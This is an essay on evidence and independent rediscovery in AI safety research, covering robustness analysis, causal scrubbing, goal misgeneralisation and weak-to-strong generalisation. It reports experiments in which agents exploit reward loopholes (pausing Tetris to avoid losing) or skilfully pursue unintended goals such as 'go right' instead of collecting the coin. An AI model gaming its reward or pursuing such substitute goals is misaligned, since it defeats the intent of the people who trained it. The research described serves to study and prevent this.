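Wimsatt took the term "robust" from the population biologist Richard Levins, who wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Levins meant that every model of a complicated system is false in some way, but if many models that are false in different ways lead to the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one falsehood.

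In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober challenged the use of agreement between models as evidence. As Weisberg reconstructs their argument, a scientist comparing several models either knows that at least one is true, knows that all are false, or doesn't know either way. If at least one is true, anything that follows from all of them must be true. In the other two cases, they argued, agreement is no evidence. Modellers usually know that all their models are false, so on this argument the method usually fails.

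Orzack and Sober also objected that Levins wanted the models to share a biological assumption, which means they can't be independent. *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft, 2010) quotes their conclusion that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

Levins replied that he had never offered robustness as a substitute for observation. Scientists use observation to help choose the assumption the models share, and later to test its consequences. Weisberg accepts that Orzack and Sober's argument is valid for arbitrary sets of models, but thinks a well-chosen set can support a more modest conclusion than a direct claim about the world.

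He illustrates this with Lotka and Volterra's predator-prey model, in which the average ratio of predators to prey is proportional to the prey's growth rate divided by the predators' death rate. A pesticide that kills both species lowers the prey's growth rate and raises the predators' death rate, so the ratio falls and prey become relatively more common. This still happens when modellers add a limit on the number of prey, and when they also limit how much each predator can eat.

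The models support the conditional claim that if prey growth mostly controls the number of predators, and predator deaths mostly control the number of prey, then a general pesticide will favour the prey. Only observation can show whether a particular lake or field meets the condition. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* adds that a robust result can still be false, because it may depend on a false component that all the models share.

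Orzack and Sober showed that agreement among false models doesn't guarantee that their shared conclusion is true, but evidence doesn't have to be a guarantee. The dispute seems best settled by asking whether the models would be more likely to agree if the conclusion were true than if it were false. The answer depends on which false assumptions they share.

### Ruling out rivals

Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that a new piece of evidence helps when it rules out a rival explanation that the earlier evidence had not ruled out. He thinks philosophers have been wrong to ask for independence instead.

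His main example began in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Brown first thought the movement might be peculiar to the pollen of one plant, but pollen from other plants moved too. Powdered minerals also moved, which suggested that the cause was not a force in living matter. Decades later the physicist Jean Perrin cited a long series of such results as evidence that movements inside the liquid itself caused the jiggling, as Albert Einstein's molecular theory implied.

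The pollen and mineral experiments were not strictly independent. Both materials were suspended in water under similar conditions, so a fault in one experiment would have cast doubt on the other. But if a living force caused the movement, the minerals should have kept still, so testing them distinguished between two explanations even though only the material changed.

Schupbach shows that the gain from ruling out a rival explanation depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it fitted the earlier evidence. Suppose someone watches pollen grains move and gives a 30 per cent chance that movements in the liquid are the cause, 50 per cent to a living force, and 20 per cent to other causes that would also move minerals. If mineral grains then move too, the living force is ruled out, and the chance for movements in the liquid rises to 30/50, or 60 per cent. If the living force had started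 at only 5 per cent and the other causes at 65, ruling it out would have raised the figure only from 30 to about 32 per cent. Testing another kind of pollen would have barely changed the figure, even if many botanists had done it independently.

The same reasoning applies to interpretability. Even if several teams had scored sparse autoencoder features on trained models and all reported high scores, the scores could still have come from something that an untrained network also has. The tests on random networks showed that this explained much of the result. One well-chosen test can therefore be more informative than several rediscoveries.

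Two groups can reach the same result because it is correct, but also because one copied the other, they share a habit, or they used the same tool. A lack of contact between the groups rules out copying but not a shared habit. Different training makes a shared habit less likely, but if both groups used the same software, a fault in it could still explain why they agree.

Harris accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but doubts that it works for many comparisons between models. A hypothesis about the climate can't by itself explain why two computer models agree, because the models might have nothing to do with the climate. The explanation also requires that both models be suitable for the question, and not just by luck. If the models contradict each other on an important point, they can't both be suitable in this sense. If the point is unimportant, we already expect their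 results to agree, so the agreement rules nothing out.

Harris compares this to a detective questioning people in two rooms. In one room, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all promised to give the same answer, so the detective learns nothing from the interviews after the first. In the other room, exactly one person saw the murder, and the detective doesn't know who. If everyone separately names the same suspect, the detective should become more confident, because the real witness must be among them. The others didn't see the murder, so if they are right, it is for some other reason. She concludes that agreement sometimes confirms a claim in a way that Schupbach's account doesn't cover.

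### When more varied evidence confirms less

Philosophers have long held that, other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more than repetitive evidence. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions by comparing two positive results from one instrument with one positive result from each of two independent instruments. In their model, an instrument is either completely reliable or answers at random, and we don't know which.

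Let r be the chance that an instrument is reliable, and g the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive result. One positive result from each of two instruments confirms the hypothesis more than two positive results from one instrument only if 2(1 − r)(1 − g) is less than 1. This always holds when r is at least one half, but it can fail for less reliable instruments. Suppose that r = 0.2 and g = 0.2 and, for simplicity, that the instruments test the hypothesis directly. Two positive results from one instrument then have a likelihood ratio of 7.25, compared with 5.06 for one from each of two instruments. An instrument that answers at random and is seldom positive is unlikely to give two positives in a row, so two positives from the same instrument suggest that it works.

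Research groups are not much like random instruments, because a group with a mistaken assumption will probably get the same wrong answer when it repeats its study. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) changes the model so that unreliable sources have a fixed bias. With the same numbers, a second result from the same source leaves the ratio at 2.25, while one from an independent source still raises it to 5.06. Under this more realistic assumption, a result from a separate group is better evidence than a repeat by the same group.

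Another kind of variety turned out to be less dependable. Scientists usually test a hypothesis through its consequences, and they can test one consequence twice or two different ones. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, compared the two strategies. Let p be the chance that a consequence holds if the hypothesis is true, and q the chance that it holds anyway if the hypothesis is false. With a single source, testing the same consequence again confirms more when

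rpq < g(1 − r)(1 − p − q),

where g is now the chance that an unreliable source is biased towards positive results. This is possible only if p + q is less than 1. In medical language, the consequence must be more specific than sensitive: it seldom holds when the hypothesis is false, but it often fails to hold when the hypothesis is true.

In one of their examples, the source is fairly good, with r = 0.75, g = 0.33, p = 0.33 and q = 0.01. The first positive result raises belief in the hypothesis from 50 to 79 per cent. A second positive result on the same consequence leaves it at 79, but a positive result on a different consequence lowers it to 67. Even if the hypothesis is true, both consequences will hold only about one time in nine. A source with a positive bias would report both every time, so the second positive result makes bias look more likely.

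Two independent sources can also raise belief more by testing the same consequence than by testing different ones. In another example, testing one consequence twice raises belief to 85 per cent, while testing two different consequences raises it to 79 per cent.

Claveau and Grenier found that replacing one shared source with two fully independent ones always increases confirmation in their model. But a partial increase in independence can reduce it, even when the sources are probably reliable. They point out that two research teams with different equipment may still share flawed assumptions, so real groups are usually only partly independent. They conclude that favoring varied sources is a good rule of thumb with many exceptions.

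These results depend on simplified models. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference (2023)* points out that the earlier models assume an unreliable source carries no information at all, which is too harsh an assumption for most research groups. Still, the exceptions matter in practice, because people should be suspicious of another confirmation from a source that seems to confirm whatever they use it to test.

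### The ideas that only one group reached

All these calculations assume that someone picks an idea first and then checks whether a second group reached it. In practice, people usually start by noticing a match, and they seldom list the ideas that a second group could have reached but didn't.

Suppose one group has 100 ideas, of which 20 are good. A second group works on the same problems without contact and reaches each good idea with probability 0.6 and each bad one with probability 0.2. On average, it will reach 12 of the good ideas and 16 of the bad ones. About 43 per cent of the matched ideas are good, compared with 20 per cent of the whole list, so a match is evidence that an idea is good.

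Of the 72 ideas that the second group doesn't reach, only 8 (11 per cent) are good. So if a rediscovery counts in favour of an idea, the lack of one should count against it, provided that the second group was working on the same problem and had a fair chance of finding the idea.

Fame makes the bias worse. Suppose historians notice all 12 good matches, because those ideas later became important, but only 4 of the 16 bad ones. Three quarters of the matches they notice will be good, so rediscovery will look like much better evidence than it is.

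Some matches are also accidental. If two groups have 200 ideas each, there are 40,000 ways to pair an idea from one with an idea from the other. Even if only one pair in 10,000 looks alike by accident, we should expect four false matches. If we accept looser resemblances, so that one pair in 1,000 matches by accident, we should expect 40. Critics of AI safety chose the cases they discuss for their resemblance to earlier work, so some of those matches may be accidental.

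### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Redwood's researchers already knew the Stanford group's work on causal abstraction when they developed causal scrubbing. We don't know the exact probability c that they took the idea from that work, but it can't be close to zero. With the values of a and b used above, the likelihood ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.04 as c rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

The answer also depends on which part of the idea we mean. Other researchers were already swapping activations, so both groups' use of swaps confirms almost nothing. The groups may have been more independent in deciding to test a complete explanation, one that matches every part of a proposed program to a part of the network. Their agreement on this modestly supports the view that such tests are useful. But researchers can edit a network's activations at will, so they might well try swaps whether or not swaps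 make a good test. That means b is probably high, which weakens the support further.

Experience using a method is better evidence that it is useful than the fact that two groups independently developed similar methods, and Redwood's own experience with causal scrubbing was discouraging. The similarity also doesn't show that any particular explanation of a network is true, since two groups can agree on how to test explanations without having a correct one.

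Applying both methods to the same explanation can provide stronger evidence than applying one, because each catches some mistakes that the other misses. Suppose a correct explanation passes either test 90 per cent of the time and a wrong one passes 30 per cent of the time. Passing one test then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the second test made the same swaps and scored them in the same way, any explanation that passed the first would also pass the second, and the ratio would stay at 3. If the second test instead had the same pass rates among explanations that had already passed the first, passing both would have a ratio of 9.

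The real figure is probably in between, because the methods also share a weakness. A swap can put a network into a combination of activations that no real input would produce. If the network behaves differently in that state, both methods can give a misleading result for the same reason. To rule this out, researchers would need a test that doesn't rely on swaps, such as using the explanation to predict what the unaltered network will do on new inputs.

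## Did safety motives lead to different experiments?

Safety researchers may have added something even where their ideas drew on earlier work, if their worries about advanced AI led them to run experiments that nobody else had run. We can test this in a particular case by finding the closest earlier work, identifying what question, measurement or result the safety version added, and checking whether other researchers used it.

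Two cases outside interpretability have enough history for this test. In goal misgeneralisation, a system trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model outperforms the weaker model whose labels trained it.

### Stars, moons and brake lights

Researchers usually test a model on examples from the same source as its training data. In use, the model may receive examples that differ systematically from these, which is called distribution shift. It can then fail because it relied on a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data and similar test data but not elsewhere.

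*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrated this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same pattern, but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned the locations. People would have gone by shape, but nothing in the training images showed that shape was the intended rule. The same thing happens in real applications. One network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the picture.

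Geirhos and colleagues didn't claim to have discovered the problem. They listed five terms others had used for all or part of it, including dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect, so researchers in mainstream machine learning were also renaming known problems.

They also discussed reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent chooses actions and training strengthens the choices that lead to reward. One agent exploited a loophole in its reward by pausing a game of Tetris so that it would never lose. Robots trained in simulation often lost their skills in the real world. Neither example involves an agent that had a correct reward, kept its skills and used them for the wrong purpose.

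*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) comes closer. It describes a program that learns to drive by copying people. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the program learns to brake only when the light is on. This is a shortcut in a trained agent, but the program is trained without a reward, and its failure to brake is only the loss of a skill.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the missing case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game that OpenAI researchers had built to measure how well agents cope with new levels. Its levels are computer-generated. The agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

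The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned something closer to "go right".

Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent miss it far less often, and more variation helped further. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level picked it up more often than they would have by chance if it were invisible, so they didn't ignore it completely.

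In another game, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, though they were only a means of getting reward.

"Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour. Inside the network, two outputs had learned different substitutes for the coin. One output chose moves, and the other estimated future reward. The estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no noticeable difference to it. Yet when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

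The safety motive is well documented. Koch and Langosco wrote in a 2021 forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, that they hoped to convince machine learning researchers, especially those studying distribution shift, of a problem that might already seem obvious to the forum's readers. Safety writers had discussed related concerns since at least 2016, and Matthew Barnett had proposed the game with keys in 2019. The team met through AI Safety Camp, a research programme that helped fund them.

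### Losing a skill or misusing it

Langosco and colleagues claimed to have added both an example and a distinction between two kinds of failure after a distribution shift. An agent may lose its competence, or it may stay competent but pursue a different goal. In their conference slides, they illustrate the loss of competence by changing the contrast of the image the agent sees.

The difference matters because a competent agent can do more harm. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside a partner that knew the order. When they then gave it a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe that it was losing reward. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck and did little.

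To make the distinction precise, Langosco's team compared how well two explanations fit an agent's path in a small grid world. In one, the agent is pursuing some reward, and in the other, it is following a fixed rule with no aim. They reported the negative logarithm of the path's probability under each explanation, so a lower number means a better fit. A path to the goal's former location scored 14.1 under the reward explanation and 30 under the fixed-rule explanation. When the agent got stuck, its path scored 72 and 69, so the fixed-rule explanation fit slightly better. The team acknowledged that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

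Shah and colleagues extended the definition of goal misgeneralization beyond reinforcement learning and required that the model be able to do the intended task after little or no further tuning. In one of their examples, a language model was shown ten worked problems, each with two unknown quantities to ask about. When it was then given "6 + 2", it produced a question about the value of 6. A commenter on *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, a forum post about the paper, called it awkward to apply the concept of a goal to a language model. That seems right for this example, since copying the pattern of asking a question explains the behaviour just as well as a goal does.

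### Shortcut learning under a new name?

The obvious objection is that all this is shortcut learning. *HackAtari* (2024), which introduces modified Atari games for testing agents, describes goal misgeneralisation as the name for shortcut learning in deep reinforcement learning. Geirhos and colleagues had also anticipated part of the distinction when they wrote that networks that take shortcuts do generalise, but not "in the intended direction". They also warned against crediting a machine with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its behaviour. By that standard, we should say only that the CoinRun agent runs to the right, without attributing a goal to it.

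Langosco and colleagues cite Geirhos and agree that the problems are similar. But they argue that a classifier's competence is hard to separate from its aim, because a wrong label looks the same whichever failed. The two can be separated in a game, where knowing how to get through a level is different from knowing what earns reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe the difference as an emphasis on shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies.

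The reply is right about measurement. An ordinary benchmark gives a score of zero both to an agent that dies in the first few seconds and to one that runs past the coin, but Langosco's team counted the two failures separately.

It is less clear that "goal" explains more than "shortcut" does. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to testing this. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in a maze, most of them on one object and then another. They gave each trained agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first.

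If an agent's choices are consistent in their sense, each object has a score, and the probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. An agent that chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often, should choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the more frequent choice for about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Agents also kept some preference for features of their first object after training on the second.

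These agents clearly didn't behave at random in unfamiliar situations. But an agent that heads for anything shaped like a cross would also choose consistently, so the result doesn't rule out that plainer description. Goal misgeneralisation looks like another case where safety researchers renamed an existing idea and cited the earlier work, but they also added a useful distinction and an experiment that separates its two sides.

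### What others did with it

Safety researchers were among the first to build on the experiment. *CoinRun* (2023) reuses the moved coin to test an algorithm that keeps learning in the new levels without reward information. Abdel Sadek and colleagues developed a theory of when the problem can arise. If total reward is between 0 and 1, and "go to the corner" and "get the cheese" call for different behaviour in only 1 per cent of training levels, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore never correct this behaviour.

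Their remedy is to keep choosing levels with the highest regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best achievable score. For an agent that ignores the cheese, those are levels with the cheese away from the corner. They proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum can't misgeneralise badly, if training can include such levels and the reward in them is correct. In their experiments, existing regret-based training methods did better than ordinary training but still sometimes failed. Other reinforcement learning researchers had developed those methods to speed up training and make agents more robust, so the safety researchers were applying mainstream methods to a problem they had named.

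A mainstream machine learning group at the Technical University of Darmstadt took up the idea. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) cites both Langosco's team and Geirhos, and reports a similar problem in the video game Pong. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so agents learned to position their own paddle by watching the opponent's.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this more widely. They mostly made the games easier, because an agent that does worse on a harder game may just be bad at adapting. In their version of Pong, for example, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. Agents of every kind they tested did worse overall on the modified games, whereas people coped far better in a study with 128 participants.

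This is good evidence of shortcuts, but it doesn't measure what Langosco's team set out to study. An agent that misses the ball because its opponent has stopped moving has lost its competence and isn't skilfully pursuing another goal. The Darmstadt researchers adopted the term and the general worry, but mostly left out the distinction between these two failures, which was supposed to justify the term.

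### Strong students of weak teachers

Companies train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know what would happen once models produce work that people can't judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

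"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes its problem as a special type of weakly supervised learning, in which models train on unreliable labels. Much of the research in that field deals with random errors, which tend to cancel out. If 101 similar examples each have a 60 per cent chance of carrying the right label, and the errors are independent, the majority label is right about 98 per cent of the time. A weak model's errors are harder to remove because they are systematic. If it labels every sarcastic review as positive, having it label more sarcastic reviews won't correct the error.

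Self-training and distillation are also close precedents. In self-training, a model's predictions on unlabelled data become labels for further training. In distillation, a usually smaller student model is trained to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Burns and colleagues cite work from 2018 and 2020 in which the student was at least as capable as the teacher, but those students started from random weights and were also trained on correct labels. Perhaps the closest precedent is from 2020, when Yue Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model on labels from simple hand-written rules.

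Burns and colleagues added a deliberately large gap between supervisor and student, and a way to measure how much of it the student closes. They first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and used its predictions to label new examples. They trained the large model on those predictions and, for comparison, trained another copy of it on correct labels. The performance gap recovered is

(result − weak) / (ceiling − weak),

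where "weak" is the small model's accuracy, "result" is the accuracy of the large model trained on its labels, and "ceiling" is that of the copy trained on correct labels. If these are 60, 80 and 90 per cent, the student has recovered 20 of 30 points, or two thirds of the gap. The measure is unstable when the gap is small. With a weak score of 80 and a ceiling of 82, a single point changes it by half.

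The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and covered a ten-million-fold range of training computation.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Effect of the best added method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | More than 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size | Better results, especially for larger students |
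| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | A further 10 to 20 percentage points |

For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a training term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. They say this term closely resembles a 2004 method for learning from partly labelled data. For chess, they used a chain of models, each supervising a somewhat larger one. For the preference task, they first trained the student on the text of the conversations, without data on which answers people preferred.

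The preference task had the worst results, though it matters most for safety because companies use preference models to train their assistants. No method worked on all three tasks. Burns and colleagues also warned that their experiments differ from the real problem in two ways that could make the results look too good. First, a future model may find human errors easy to imitate because it has read so much human writing, whereas their students had little practice at imitating small models. Second, the students' training text probably included people solving similar tasks, which may have made the students' knowledge of those tasks easier to draw out than superhuman knowledge would be.

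### What learning theorists made of it

Within six months, theorists were explaining the result with older ideas. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the prediction of numbers, with squared error as the measure. They call the student's remaining disagreement with the weak labels its misfit, and proved that

student's error ≤ weak model's error − misfit.

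A small example shows why. Suppose the right answers to two questions are 0 and 0, and the weak model answers 3 and 4. The student can give any number for the first question, but what it learned in pretraining forces it to answer 0 to the second. The closest it can get to the weak model's answers is 3 and 0. The weak model's total squared error is 9 + 16 = 25, and the student's is 9. By Pythagoras's theorem, the difference of 16 equals the misfit, (4 − 0)². The student does better because it can't reproduce the weak model's mistake on the second question.

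The theorem assumes that the student can represent the right answers, and that it can learn any average of two functions it can learn. The guarantee is weaker if the student can only approximate the right answers or is trained on a limited number of examples. The theorem also doesn't guarantee any gain for a student that copies its teacher perfectly.

Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion for classification by building on the theory of self-training and weak supervision. In their account, a student corrects its teacher's mistakes when it can't fit them without making others. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) drew on another older literature, about moving what a model has learned from one task to another. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the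 Squared Loss* (2025) extended Charikar's result to classification.

Other researchers have tested the effect itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) follows an earlier reproduction with publicly available models and uses 12 pairs of them on 15 of the original language tasks. It also offers a different explanation, that the weak supervisor may be able to answer questions the student can't. Burns and colleagues had described the supervisor as drawing out abilities the student already has. If a student can answer 60 questions out of 100, its supervisor can answer 70, and 45 of those are the same, together they can answer 85. The student could then end up better than either model was at the start.

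If this explains much of the gain, the experiment is a less encouraging analogy for human supervision. People may have little to teach a model that already knows almost everything they know, so combining their knowledge with the model's would produce a smaller gain.

Researchers were still working on the theory in 2026. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls the phenomenon a "workhorse" for studying imperfect supervision, but criticizes earlier theories for not deriving the difference between the weak and strong models' internal features from the training process. It studies training in small networks that learn to estimate reward. The papers cited in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) apply the idea to vision, reasoning and trustworthiness, and one examines whether it still works with spurious correlations, which connects it to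 shortcut learning.

Some newer work uses weak models for something other than labels. *CritICL* (2026) uses small models' typical failures to help a larger model when it answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a strong model's answers and the strong model revises them. On the 60 problems from two years of a mathematics contest, the weak model scored 40 per cent and the strong model 71.67 per cent, which rose to 75 per cent with the criticism. The gain is about two problems, so this result alone would not be much evidence.

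Weak-to-strong generalisation passes the test more easily than goal misgeneralisation. Other researchers adopted its set-up and measurement as well as its name, and older learning theory proved quite relevant to both.

### Would someone else have done it anyway?

An experiment can be new and useful even if someone else would have run it a year later. To judge how much the safety motive mattered, we need to know how long the experiment had been possible and whether anyone else had a reason to run it.

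CoinRun had been public since late 2018, many researchers were using it to study generalisation, and moving the coin takes only a small change to the game. Yet nobody seems to have published the result until May 2021. Safety researchers were slow too. They had been discussing the problem for about five years when the results appeared, and Rohin Shah wrote that he was glad someone had finally run the experiments.

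Mainstream researchers did have a reason to run a similar experiment. Geirhos's stars-and-moons experiment has the same design as CoinRun, in which a feature predicts the answer in training but not in the test. Others also found related problems in agents. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes "policy confounding", in which an agent that keeps following the same routes learns habits that fail when it leaves them, and *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists evidence of this from as early as 2018.

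*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the design to language models that use tools. In training, factual questions required a web search and came with a particular cue, while mathematics questions required running code. When the researchers added the cue to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web. They describe this as a spurious correlation and measure it with a 2019 method that compares a model's average error with its error on the worst-affected group. A researcher who had never heard of goal misgeneralisation could have designed this experiment, but that doesn't show that anyone would have done so by 2021. Researchers who publish after CoinRun may also have learned from it.

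The safety motive probably mattered more for the weak-to-strong experiment. Researchers who use weak labels to save money want the best labels they can afford, so they have little reason to train GPT-4 on a much weaker model's guesses when better labels are available. The design makes sense mainly to someone who expects that one day no better supervisor will exist. A lack of suitable models doesn't explain the delay, at least for a small version of the experiment, because pretrained language models of several sizes had been public since 2019. The effect might have been weaker in such small models, though.

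In other sciences, the estimated chance that someone else would publish the same experiment is 2 to 3 per cent a year, or 10 to 14 per cent over five years. That is probably too low for subjects as crowded as these. A plausible guess is that someone would have moved the coin, or done something equivalent, within a few years, but that the test on ChatGPT preferences would have happened only once a company became worried about supervising its own models.

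Unpublished work would be better evidence than any of this. Conference submissions, including rejected ones, and code from before May 2021 or December 2023 would show whether anyone outside the safety community was close to the idea before they could have got it from the published papers.

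## Can two separate communities do better than one?

The weak-to-strong experiment came from people whose worries gave them a reason to try it when few others had one. A field may therefore gain from a second community, even one that sometimes repeats old work, if its members try approaches that everyone else would have ignored. Philosophers of science have built simple mathematical models of when this happens.

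### Ten researchers and two methods

Philip Kitcher, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), described a conflict between what is sensible for each scientist and what is best for the field. Suppose everybody agrees that one of two methods is more likely to reveal the structure of an important molecule. If every chemist uses the better method, the field has no alternative if it fails. Geologists came close to this in the 1920s and 1930s, when calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did, even if they were being unreasonable.

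Dividing the work helps because each extra person on a method usually adds less than the last. In one version of Kitcher's model, a method with n workers succeeds with probability p(1 − e^−kn), where p is its chance of success with unlimited workers and k is how quickly extra workers help. He assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, so we can add their chances. With ten researchers, k = 0.3, and p equal to 0.5 for the first method and 0.3 for the second, the results are:

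| Researchers on each method | First method succeeds | Second method succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 47.5% | 0% | 47.5% |
| 8 and 2 | 45.5% | 13.5% | 59.0% |
| 7 and 3 | 43.9% | 17.8% | 61.7% |
| 6 and 4 | 41.7% | 21.0% | 62.7% |
| 5 and 5 | 38.8% | 23.3% | 62.1% |

The best split puts six people on one method and four on the other. Moving the first person off the crowded method lowers its chance of success by less than one percentage point and gives the other method a chance of nearly 8 per cent. With these values of k and n, somebody should try the second method unless the first is about 15 times as promising.

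Researchers who pick the more promising method will all pick the first. Kitcher suggested that ambition can correct this. Suppose there is a prize for finding the structure, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. When all ten use the first method, each has a 4.8 per cent chance of winning, but anyone who switches to the second alone would have a 7.8 per cent chance. Researchers keep switching until seven use the first method and three use the second, when nobody gains by moving. The field's chance of success is then only one percentage point below the best possible.

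Ambition doesn't help if a method needs a critical mass of workers before it makes progress, because a researcher who switches to it alone achieves almost nothing. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. A community with its own funders and training programmes can do the same, and this may be the strongest argument the model offers for AI safety as a separate community.

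The model depends on generous assumptions. Kitcher admits that real scientists don't know these probabilities and treats them as an idealised version of their rough judgements that an approach is overcrowded. Ryan Muldoon and a co-author, whose criticism appears on the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, argue that slightly weakening two key assumptions changes how such models behave.

### What a second success is worth

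If both methods can succeed, the best division of researchers between them depends on the value of a second success. Scientists usually credit only whoever makes a discovery first. Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this rule distributes researchers efficiently when later successes bring society little extra benefit, which he considers typical of science.

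An example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose approach A has a 60 per cent chance of solving a problem and approach B, independently, has a 20 per cent chance. A new researcher could raise A's chance to 65 per cent or B's to 27 per cent. Joining A adds 5 × 0.8 = 4 percentage points to the chance that at least one approach succeeds. Joining B adds only 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 points, because B's success makes no difference when A also succeeds.

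But joining B raises the chance of getting both solutions by 4.2 points, compared with 1 point for joining A. If the second solution is worth more than three eighths as much as the first, the researcher should join B. A rule that rewards only the first solution gives that benefit no weight. Strevens notes in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) that two cures for a disease can do more good than one if they help partly different patients.

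A second result is also valuable when the first may be wrong. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues that Kitcher and Strevens's defence of the priority rule assumes findings will replicate, but that the rule discourages people from checking them. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), none of ten papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. This is weak evidence that nobody checks such claims, since the sample is tiny and a paper can't cite later replications.

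Stein (2021) found that, in practice, losing a race to publish had only modest effects on scientists' careers. Credit also doesn't always go to whoever was first. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that people credit a discovery to the first person they hear made it. James Sakoda published a checkerboard model of segregation one journal issue before Thomas Schelling published a special case of it, but social scientists call the model Schelling's, partly because he went on to write a popular book. If two communities first hear about different discoverers, each can credit its own member, which weakens the penalty for duplicating work.

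### When hearing less helps

In Kitcher's model, researchers spread out across different approaches because they want a prize. Kevin Zollman showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that researchers who always choose the approach they think best may also stay spread out if they hear less from each other.

He gives the example of four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they favour, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both tests happen to come out slightly against it. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so by Bayes' rule each result multiplies the odds that the new treatment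 is better by two thirds.

If all four see both results, even the most optimistic researcher's probability falls from 0.66 to 0.46. Everyone then works on the old treatment, so they learn nothing more about the new one and never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen to about 0.56, and she would have run another test.

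The full model, which Zollman took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, works like this:

1. Each researcher starts with a random belief about whether the new option is better.
2. Each uses the option that currently looks better and gets results that depend partly on luck.
3. Each updates by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of their neighbours in the network.
4. They repeat the last two steps until everyone has abandoned the new option, or everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that it is better.

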